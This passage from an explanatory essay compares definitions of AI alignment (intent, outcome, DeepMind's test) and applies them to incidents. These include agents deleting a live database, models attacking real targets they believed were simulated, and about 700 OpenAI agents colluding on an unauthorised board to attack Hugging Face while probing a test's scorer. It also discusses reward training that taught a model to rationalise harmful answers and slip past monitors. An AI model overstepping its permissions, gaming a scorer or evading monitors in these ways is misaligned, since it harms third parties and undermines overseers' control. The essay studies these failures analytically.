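Christiano accepts in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* that a broader definition would be defensible. He prefers the narrow one because he thinks the broader one includes many problems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. The point about techniques fits the "orders_copy" case well, since an accurate list of live databases would have prevented the honest mistake but would not have stopped an agent that didn't care which databases were live. The point about urgency is harder to assess. Shah gave a similar reason in a comment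 on the essay, writing that an AI system that is trying to help could certainly make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause something like human extinction.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the line between misunderstanding someone's wishes and having a different aim is unclear. Suppose an AI system infers a man's wishes from his behavior, and wrongly assumes that people always get what they want. He often misses his train, so the system concludes that he wants to miss it and starts making him late. One could describe the system as trying to please him and failing, or as pursuing something he never wanted. Telling it that he hates being late would help to decide between these descriptions, since a system that was trying to fulfill his wishes should change its plan.

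Kosoy also imagined an AI system that becomes convinced it is in a simulation and does something irreversible because the simulated user would have approved. Shah replied that he saw no argument that this was likely, since the first very advanced systems might not think about simulations at all. Mythos 5 has since used the belief that it was in a simulation to justify attacking real targets. But Mythos 5 had misread a badly configured test, whereas Kosoy was describing a deliberate attack on the system's beliefs.

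### Judging a system by what it brings about

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with extinction risk from AI, contrasts intent alignment with "outcome alignment", meaning that the system's effects match what is good. He grants that intent alignment is the cleaner concept and covers what he considers the most important problems today. But he worries that researchers could lose sight of outcomes, which are closer to what people ultimately care about, while perfecting a narrower technical idea.

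Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. He says intent alignment and capability robustness are together enough for this. Capability robustness means that the agent pursues its objective competently even in unfamiliar conditions. The agent that deletes live orders by honest mistake has good intent, but it is not impact aligned because it lacks capability robustness. Hubinger and Christiano differ here mainly over which property should be called simply "alignment".

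Bensinger admits that outcome alignment, as he defines it, doesn't separate alignment research from work on making AI more capable. Teaching a surgical robot to hold a scalpel more steadily would improve outcomes, but few people would call it alignment research. He suggests asking whether research makes harder outcomes achievable or improves outcomes at a given level of difficulty. By that standard, training an agent to check a database before deleting it looks more like alignment work, since an agent that can delete a database can usually also read its contents.

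An outcome definition can also count a hostile system as aligned. One critic found it odd to call an AI aligned if it wants to kill everyone and refrains only because it would not get away with it. Bensinger answered that people call two countries aligned without supposing that either cares about the other as much as about itself. That is a fair point about ordinary English, but a company buying an AI system would want to know whether it behaves well because of its aims or because of its restraints, since restraints can fail.

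### What DeepMind counts as knowing

Whether DeepMind counts an error as misalignment depends on whether the system knew about the harm. Shah and colleagues use a "very expansive" notion of knowing, so many errors that seem honest count as misalignment, even when the model hides nothing. This notion covers sincere beliefs that come from training, like those of the imaginary stock trader, and "instinctive" biases that a model has learned without ever reasoning about them.

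For example, a hiring assistant that learned from past decisions might mark down applicants from certain schools without mentioning schools in its reasoning. On the intent view, the assistant might be making an honest mistake. On DeepMind's view, if the developer did not want this, the assistant is misaligned, because the cause lies in what it learned. Shah and colleagues group risks by the remedies they need. A developer can look for a learned bias during training, but no amount of training would teach a model that a particular transmission line needs maintenance.

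Their definition of a mistake is also narrower than the everyday one. It covers "a short sequence of outputs" that directly causes harm. The Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so the run as a whole would fit the definition poorly even if the model had been completely sincere.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* shows how training can produce a convenient misreading. The researchers taught gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, a set of rules that included never helping anyone cause serious harm. They then trained it further with rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Before 92 per cent of its harmful answers, the trained model reasoned that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv, an improvised knife, is "just a small weapon". When the researchers gave the original model the same rewards without first teaching it the rules, it reasoned this way before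 only 34 per cent of its harmful answers.

Missing information is a poor explanation for such answers, though a single one might look like a misunderstanding of the rules. When the researchers reminded the models of the rules, the rate of harmful answers stayed far above its original level. By DeepMind's test, such an answer is clearly misaligned, however sincere the argument about the shiv may be. On the intent view, the judgment depends on whether the model believed the argument or only produced it on the way to an answer that training had rewarded, and we can't tell which from the written reasoning.

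### Whether philosophical skill is part of alignment

Under Christiano's definition, moral errors are failures of competence. Dai objected that this excludes from alignment some problems he considers urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. Calling them competence problems could suggest that they matter less. Christiano conceded that he should not have used urgency to justify his definition, because a definition is a bad way to set research priorities. He still wanted to be able to discuss the two kinds of problem separately.

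A writer on LessWrong made the more radical argument that competence at philosophy cannot be separated from alignment. He began by imagining that one living person becomes a quadrillion times more powerful. He tentatively guessed that fewer than 100 people alive today would probably avoid an irreversible catastrophe if given such power. He thought a religious leader, for instance, might well keep the world religious forever. A commenter thought the number was far too low, arguing that more than 1 per cent of people would let the world carry on deliberating as it does now.

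The argument depends on the claim that people's values often come from how they reason. Suppose a man believes that everyone is selfish and so acts selfishly. Others respond in kind, which confirms his belief. If he reasoned better, he might try being generous and find that people were generous in return. Better reasoning could then change his aims as well as his skill at pursuing them. Another commenter replied that this need not be true of an AI system. A machine built to make as many paper clips as possible could become a much better reasoner and still have only that goal.

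Christiano's essay offers a reply that holds even if the argument is right. He does not insist on the word "alignment", but thinks the problem of getting a system to try needs some name to distinguish it from "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy". Doctors similarly need separate names for the heart and the lungs, although neither works for long without the other. The argument also has more force for a system that will shape a civilisation's values than for a coding agent. The agent at PocketOS lacked information about which data were on the volume, which moral philosophy could not have supplied.

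*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) suggests that alignment and philosophical competence can even work against each other. Nobody has worked out what values fundamentally are, so a philosophically competent AI should be uncertain about it. That uncertainty seems hard to reconcile with complete alignment to anyone's values.

### Five verdicts on four cases

The table applies the three definitions to four incidents. The Claude runs need two rows because the replays gave different results for the two models.

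| Incident | Alignment failure by intent? | By outcome? | By DeepMind's test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Probably not | Yes | Probably not, unless training taught the agent to guess |
| Claude research model takes a real target for a simulated one | Probably not | Yes | Probably, if its bias came from training |
| Mythos 5 does the same | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| 737 MAX crashes | No, or the question does not apply | Yes | No |
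| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Under the outcome view, all of these incidents get the same verdict, partly because they all did harm. The verdict therefore doesn't help anyone choose between remedies.

The intent view and DeepMind's test differ most clearly on the research model. It backed off in every replay where researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the target was real, which is good evidence that it did not want to attack real companies. But it tended to favour the belief that let it continue, and training plausibly contributed to that tendency. If training did contribute, the model was well-meaning by Christiano's definition but misaligned by DeepMind's. Mythos 5 is an easier case because it often went ahead in replays even after writing that its target might be real.

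Whether the 737 MAX case counts as an alignment failure depends on what one includes in the system. The flight-control software, MCAS, did what its designers intended with the reading it received, but the software and the faulty sensor together did not. One could argue that the software also failed because Boeing's engineers would have wanted it to ignore an absurd reading, but this applies the outcome standard again, since it judges the software by whether it achieved their wishes. MCAS followed fixed rules, so saying it was "trying" to prevent a stall is at most a figure of speech.

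### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify than the table suggests. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

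An agent that was unsure what its testers wanted might have studied the scorer to find out, just as a student may ask how an essay will be marked only to learn what the examiners are looking for. On Christiano's definition, an agent with that motive could be trying to do what its principal wants. Alternatively, the agent might have wanted a high score whatever the testers intended. Either motive would lead an agent to study the scorer, so METR's finding does not show which one the agent had.

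The agents' written reasoning about permission is stronger evidence. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon*, they noted that the attack was out of scope. An agent that notes this and attacks anyway knows the act is unwanted, so it is not making an honest mistake, even if its curiosity about the scorer is innocent. The same paper suggests that training that rewards rule-breaking may have contributed to the incident, though its experiments used a much smaller model.

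The same verdict may not apply to all 700 agents. An agent that joined late might have read messages describing the attack as part of the exercise and believed them. Its mistake would then be like that of an employee who follows colleagues into a restricted room, assuming someone has permission. The harm does not clearly count as a structural risk in DeepMind's sense, because better isolation might have prevented it.

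OpenAI could learn more about the motive by repeating the test in a sealed copy and telling the agents at the start exactly how the scorer works. If they no longer attacked, curiosity about the scorer would be a likely cause of the original attack. That would not excuse it, because a well-meaning agent should be willing to finish a test without knowing how it will be scored.

### When the system should have checked

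People often blame someone for not knowing something. The philosopher Holly Smith discusses a well-meaning doctor who harms a premature baby's eyes by giving too much oxygen. He does not know the treatment is dangerous because he has not kept up with the medical journals that warn against it. Smith calls his earlier failure to inform himself the "benighting act", and much of the debate about culpable ignorance concerns how far blame for that failure extends to the harm.

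In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident times the damage the accident would cause. This is almost the same as the rule for when an agent should check before acting. An overconfident agent that deletes a valuable database to save the engineer on duty a minute would be negligent by Hand's test.

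The agent might still be honest, because it would pass by its own estimate of the risk. Courts usually compare people with a reasonable person in the same position, so a sincere belief doesn't protect someone who should have known better. Developers could similarly compare an AI system with a fresh copy of the same model. Copies of Mythos 5 read most of the evidence correctly when researchers asked about it directly, so the model's ignorance was largely avoidable.

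Criminal law's categories fit these incidents better than a choice between honest and dishonest. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state laws, separates people who act purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. A reckless person knowingly disregards a serious risk, while a negligent person is unaware of a risk they should have noticed. By analogy, Mythos 5 was reckless when it estimated a 5 per cent chance that the target was real and continued. The agents that called the Hugging Face attack out of scope acted knowingly, at least about the lack of permission. The PocketOS agent was negligent if the danger never came up in its reasoning, and reckless if it did. MCAS could check only what Boeing had programmed it to check, so any negligence would be Boeing's.

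Negligence is hard to classify under the intent view, because skipping a check is compatible with good intent if the agent misjudged the risk, but not if it saw the risk and cared more about finishing. DeepMind's test has a different problem, in that its result can depend on which fact we consider. The PocketOS agent could not have predicted that the volume held live data, but it could have predicted that it was about to delete something it had not looked at. The harm was a mistake with respect to the first fact, but arguably not the second.

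### How graders draw the line

Researchers who count failures need a rule they can apply to thousands of runs. Some rules consider intent. For example, one grader excuses an AI system for stopping a rescue if the system misunderstood the override code. Other rules ignore what the system believed, such as one used in a set of office tasks, where a program counted every unauthorised change.

Whether a grader counts honest mistakes as failures can greatly change the reported failure rate. Suppose an agent stops the rescue in ten runs out of 100, and in eight of those it misunderstood the code. A grader that excuses misunderstandings reports a failure rate of 2 per cent, and one that counts them reports 10 per cent. A researcher looking for malicious models needs the lower figure, but a rescue service deciding whether to use the agent needs to count all ten failures.

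A project can also mix the two standards. The honesty rule in *It's Just a Small Weapon* forbids the model to assert what it "believes to be false", so an honest mistake doesn't break the rule. But the automated judge that selected training examples was given only the final answers, and was instructed to count an answer as a violation if it "asserts something false". It therefore rejected honest mistakes along with lies. This may be sensible for choosing good examples, but the number of rejected answers would be a poor measure of dishonesty.

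Graders that excuse misunderstandings have to rely on the model's written account of what it understood, and a model that argues itself into harmful acts can write a convincing one. In the same study, the monitors caught a smaller share of cheating on coding tasks by the models that had learned the rules than by the original model, after both had received the same reward training. It is safer to count the harm first and record the apparent intent separately, so that misjudging the intent doesn't remove the incident from the count.

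### Who fixes the fault, and how

If an incident is purely a competence failure, people outside the AI company can often fix it. After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting company could make narrower access tokens easier to create, and the owner could keep an independent backup. Only Anthropic could change how readily the model guesses instead of checking. If the agent gave too much weight to finishing the task, that change in training would be the most important repair, because the others would limit the damage from the next failure without making it less likely.

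The repairs needed after the Claude incidents depend on the diagnosis. If the incidents were mainly an operational failure, as Anthropic first suggested, the main repairs were to close the internet connection and give the models accurate instructions. Anthropic later pointed to faults in the models' reasoning, which a correctly configured test would only have hidden. A company also has a commercial reason to prefer an operational explanation, because it casts less doubt on the model the company sells.

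Calling a failure "misaligned" can also lead investigators to look in the wrong place. In the hypothetical navigation app case, an investigator could spend weeks asking whether the software had the right objective and miss that the company had never tested its recent changes together or added up the diverted traffic. Similarly, Boeing did not need to analyze MCAS's objective to make it compare two sensors.

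Either kind of misdiagnosis can leave the cause of the failure in place. If a developer mistakes a wrong aim for ignorance, it may give the agent a list of live databases and later find that the agent has disabled a security setting to finish another job. A developer that makes the opposite mistake may train the agent to be more cautious everywhere. The agent will then interrupt its users more often, and the live database will still have the misleading name "orders_copy".

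## How much risk remains once intent is right

Suppose developers could make every AI system try to do what its principal wants. No agent would hack a ticketing system it knew was off limits, but agents would still delete live databases with misleading names. Researchers disagree about how dangerous such a world would be, partly because they conflate catastrophes with the harm from smaller mistakes. Well-meaning systems could be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and still do a great deal of damage through smaller mistakes.

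### Three reasons to expect little danger

Shah and colleagues think AI mistakes are significantly less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, which they define as significant harm to humanity. Their reason is that mistakes involve no adversary. A hacker who finds one gap in a defence can use it every time, whereas an agent that misreads one folder name in a hundred will probably keep misreading them at about that rate. Engineers can measure the rate, add checks and measure again. Shah and colleagues say ordinary practices like these have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect them to work about as well on AI mistakes. They admit that human mistakes look so safe partly because they set a very high bar for severe harm.

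Christiano argued in a 2017 essay that an AI system trying to do what its overseers currently want would also let them correct it or switch it off, because they want to be able to. Researchers call this property corrigibility. Even a system that somewhat misunderstood its overseers would probably still know that they don't want to be deceived or locked out. People could then find its remaining errors and fix them with its help.

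Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, expects advanced systems to understand people well, because most human work requires it. They would therefore be unlikely to misread an instruction in an absurd and disastrous way. He worries more about systems that understand what people want and don't care.

### What DeepMind's ranking leaves open

DeepMind's ranking compares mistakes with other dangers, so it doesn't measure how large the remaining risk is. Suppose misuse and misalignment each had a 5 per cent chance of causing severe harm and mistakes had a 0.5 per cent chance. Mistakes would rank last by a wide margin, but eliminating misuse and misalignment would still leave a one-in-200 chance of severe harm.

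An AI with the right intent in Christiano's sense would also pose risks beyond those in DeepMind's category of mistakes, because that category excludes sincere errors that come from training.

The category is also limited to short sequences of outputs. Suppose an AI system sincerely advises farmers for 20 years to use a pesticide that slowly builds up in groundwater. The damage could be enormous, but the case would fit the definition poorly.

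### Does the human record carry over?

People have been able to cause a worldwide disaster quickly only since they built nuclear weapons, about 80 years ago. If an event has not happened in 80 years and we know nothing else about how likely it is, a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace gives roughly even odds that it will happen in the next 80. The rule is pessimistic because it starts by assuming that very high yearly risks are as plausible as low ones. But we still can't conclude from this 80-year record alone that a disaster is extremely unlikely over a much larger amount of risky work, and fast AI systems might do 80 years' worth in five.

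Shah and colleagues note that even AI systems with only human abilities, working at much greater scale and speed, could achieve things qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. If so, the systems' accidents might also be unlike any that people have caused. They also warn that a system becomes harder to supervise as its abilities exceed its overseer's, especially when it works at machine speed.

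People have copied a single mistake widely before. In 1970 about 85 per cent of American maize shared an inherited trait that saved seed companies the work of removing the plants' tassels. The trait also made the maize vulnerable to a new strain of fungus, which destroyed around 15 per cent of the national crop. Farmers recovered quickly because companies could go back to breeding seed without the trait. A developer could replace a faulty AI model much faster, but only if it had another model that could do the work.

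New domains are harder to make safe, because safety engineers learn largely from accidents and near misses, and a new domain has had none. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a safe replacement for the poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators. The new gases were safe in the home, and nobody thought to check for harm elsewhere. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. The damage built up over decades, which gave governments time to prevent the worst of it. An AI system that designed hundreds of new chemicals a year would create many more chances for this kind of mistake, and some of the damage might happen faster.

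DeepMind expects AI abilities to grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research, which would let developers test their safety measures at each step. Shah and colleagues concede that a single jump from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work would very likely bring a major problem nobody had foreseen. Smooth progress makes it easier to detect a new ability before it becomes dangerous, but it helps less when a system applies an existing ability to a new situation, such as using a chemist's skill on a compound that nobody has made before.

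### When correction comes too late

Good intent does not guarantee that a system will accept correction. Christiano describes someone who defines their long-term values and builds an AI system that pursues them effectively. The system would probably take power from its owner in the short term so that it could expand faster and keep the owner safer. Christiano would call this system aligned but not corrigible. His argument therefore depends on a system that serves people's present wishes, including their wish to stay in control.

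Even a corrigible system can help repair damage only if someone notices it while it can still be repaired. The agent at PocketOS readily admitted its error, but the owner got the data back because the hosting company had kept separate copies.

The obvious precaution is for a system to avoid irreversible actions with large effects until it understands people's values better. A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay thought a well-motivated system would easily see the need for this. Dai asked how it would know which actions to avoid. No action can be reversed in every detail, so "reversible" has to mean that people can undo the effects they care about, and the system is still learning what those are. For example, a decorator who paints over a door frame can restore the old colour but not the pencil marks that recorded a child's height.

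A commenter called zhukeepa made a similar argument in a separate exchange with Christiano. A system that checks its important decisions with people has to recognise which decisions are important. If it recognises 999 out of 1,000, it will make the other one without asking. This might not matter for a programmer's assistant, because the programmer can restore the earlier version of the code. But a new chief executive who misunderstands what makes a company work may ruin it, and zhukeepa thought an AI system with broad autonomy would be more like the chief executive. Christiano disagreed with much of this. He replied that a system that overlooks an important decision is not resisting correction, but he accepted that it might destroy something valuable because it didn't realise it should ask.

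Dai also worried that help from AI could change the people who are supposed to correct it. Well-meaning AI systems might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. The systems might invent entertainments far more addictive than today's video games and social media. They might also answer a sincere request for moral guidance with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. People who accepted it would see nothing to correct, and a corrigible system would keep doing what they asked.

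### Well-meant plans that end in catastrophe

A clumsy plan often fails before it does much damage. Kosoy argued that a system could meet Christiano's definition and still mistakenly produce sophisticated plans that were catastrophic for the user. Such a system would overcome the obstacles that stop a clumsier one. Anthropic's research model made a similar mistake on a small scale when it concluded from its own experiments that the real internet was a replica.

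A defender of Christiano's definition agreed that such plans were possible in theory but thought they would be quite surprising, especially if developers were also training the system to be corrigible. If the system took an irreversible step that it could predict the user would forbid, it would not be corrigible and could hardly be called intent-aligned.

Kosoy thought this reply conceded that good intent was not enough without corrigibility. She added that the system might not predict a refusal. In her simulation example, it would correctly predict that the simulated user would agree. The real user might also agree if someone had manipulated them. The defence works well when a system is wrong about the world but right about what its user would say, but it fails when the same false belief distorts both. In that case, asking the user is the only reliable check.

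Dai put a different case to Christiano, in which an AI system runs simulations so detailed that the people in them are conscious and can suffer. Some philosophers call this mindcrime. The system never asks its user about it because it does not realise the user would find it abhorrent. Christiano said he would call this a catastrophic mistake but not a failure of alignment. He also agreed that his approach would not produce a perfectly safe system, since that would require a perfect understanding of physics and of every relevant moral fact.

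Dai replied that he was comparing the system with a typical human assistant. People are born with much of what they need to understand other people, while an AI system has to learn it. Dai thought that until it had learned enough, it would either refuse many useful jobs or make far more mistakes than a person would. But Christiano thought understanding the user was only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is, and he saw no clear reason why an AI system that had reached human level overall would be worse at it.

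Language models have since come to understand people better than Dai's argument might suggest, probably because they learn from so much human writing. This also supports Ngo's expectation. But a system can understand people in general without knowing about a particular company's database, and a model may fail to use what it understands, as Mythos 5 did. Understanding ordinary people also wouldn't settle whether a simulation can suffer, because people don't know that either.

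### An aligned system that builds an unaligned one

One mistake on Christiano's list is building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. This removes the protection that good intent provided, because the first system would welcome correction but its successor might resist it.

The danger grows if AI systems take over safety research. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automated research and AI progress will speed each other up, leaving people very little time to react to problems. In the 2025 podcast episode *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan asked Albanie, one of Shah's co-authors, what would happen if developers needed new safety measures every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that they would have to leave much of the work to AI systems. He acknowledged that using one aligned assistant to align its successor is a serious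 challenge. He said developers would have to stop if they could not make a strong case that it was safe to continue.

That safeguard depends on people recognising a bad safety case, and AI systems might have written most of it. A sincere AI could still write a bad one. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent ran weak tests and concluded that the detector it was looking for could not exist. The graders recognised that the argument was flawed, but they had already worked on the same question. Developers who received a new safety argument every three days would not have that advantage.

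Small risks also add up over generations. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AI has a 5 per cent chance of building a successor with the wrong aims, and people catch four out of five such errors. The chance of an undetected failure is then 1 per cent per generation and about 10 per cent over ten generations. If people catch only half of the errors, the chance over ten generations is about 22 per cent. The risk might fall if each generation does better research than the last. But one undetected failure could carry over to later generations, because the unaligned system might deliberately build successors that share its aims.

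### One disaster or many small losses

All three reasons for optimism apply mainly to catastrophe and much less to the total amount of ordinary harm. That total can grow even as errors become rarer, because it also depends on how much work people hand over to AI systems.

Suppose people ask AI systems a billion medical questions a year, and one answer in 100,000 causes a death. That is 10,000 deaths a year. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people averages 1,000 deaths a year. In this example, ordinary mistakes kill ten times as many people on average, although DeepMind would probably not count any single mistake as severe harm.

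If one answer in 50,000 also saved a life, the systems would save 20,000 people a year and do more good than harm. This would not help the patients killed by bad advice, but a government deciding whether to ban medical chatbots would have to consider both the deaths and the lives saved. Systems that pose a catastrophic risk may have similar benefits, but these could not compensate people for the loss of their civilisation.

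Ordinary harm is also easier to learn from. Ten thousand deaths would give researchers plenty of data in which to look for a pattern, if someone recorded the cases. A catastrophe might happen without any earlier accident of the same kind. Safety engineering therefore works best against frequent mistakes, while preventing a disaster depends more on people imagining the right failure in advance.

### What experts expect by 2030

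Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity to estimate how much harm each risk they knew about would do in the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant harm such as more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy.

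The average estimated chance of catastrophe from AI systems pursuing their own goals against people's was 9 per cent if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, and about 17 per cent if they added none. For lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to competence failure, the estimate was between 5 and 10 per cent with precautions. The two estimates with precautions therefore differed by at most about four percentage points, and neither risk was among the five with the highest expected severity.

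This supports DeepMind's ranking less than one might expect, but it does not refute it, because the study's categories mix the two causes. The highest-rated risk, AI with dangerous capabilities, includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. The fifth, false information, covers systems that mislead people inadvertently, which is largely a competence failure. One expert illustrated the risk of AI pursuing its own goals with a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database, and imagined the mayhem if an agent did the same to the US aviation authority's passenger records. But the coding agent might have deleted the table by mistake.

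One of the experts thought robustness failures would most likely cause harm at the middle level, which for physical and financial harm meant up to 99 deaths or $100 million in losses. But the expert thought a catastrophe was possible if fragile AI systems ran critical infrastructure or defence without a fallback. Many small losses could also reach the financial threshold without a sudden disaster. If agents' mistakes cost ten million businesses $2,000 a year each, the total would reach $100 billion in five years.

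The comparison between the percentages is more reliable than the percentages themselves. If the 24 risks were independent and each had only a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate, and they note that the risks are probably correlated. They also warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Still, the estimates are high by the usual standards of risk management. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks.

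The experts made these estimates for the world they expected by 2030, in which some systems might still have the wrong aims. If every system had the right aims, failures of robustness might do less harm, because systems would ask more questions and report their errors. But these failures might also do more harm, because people would trust the systems with more important work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers unreliable systems separately from loss of control. It warns that agents pose greater risks because they act on their own, so people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. It concludes that current techniques can lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. This judgment applies to the techniques available in early 2026, whatever the systems are trying to do. A hospital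 that needs a medication system to be wrong less than once in a million doses would have to reject one that failed once in a thousand, even if the system was well-intentioned.
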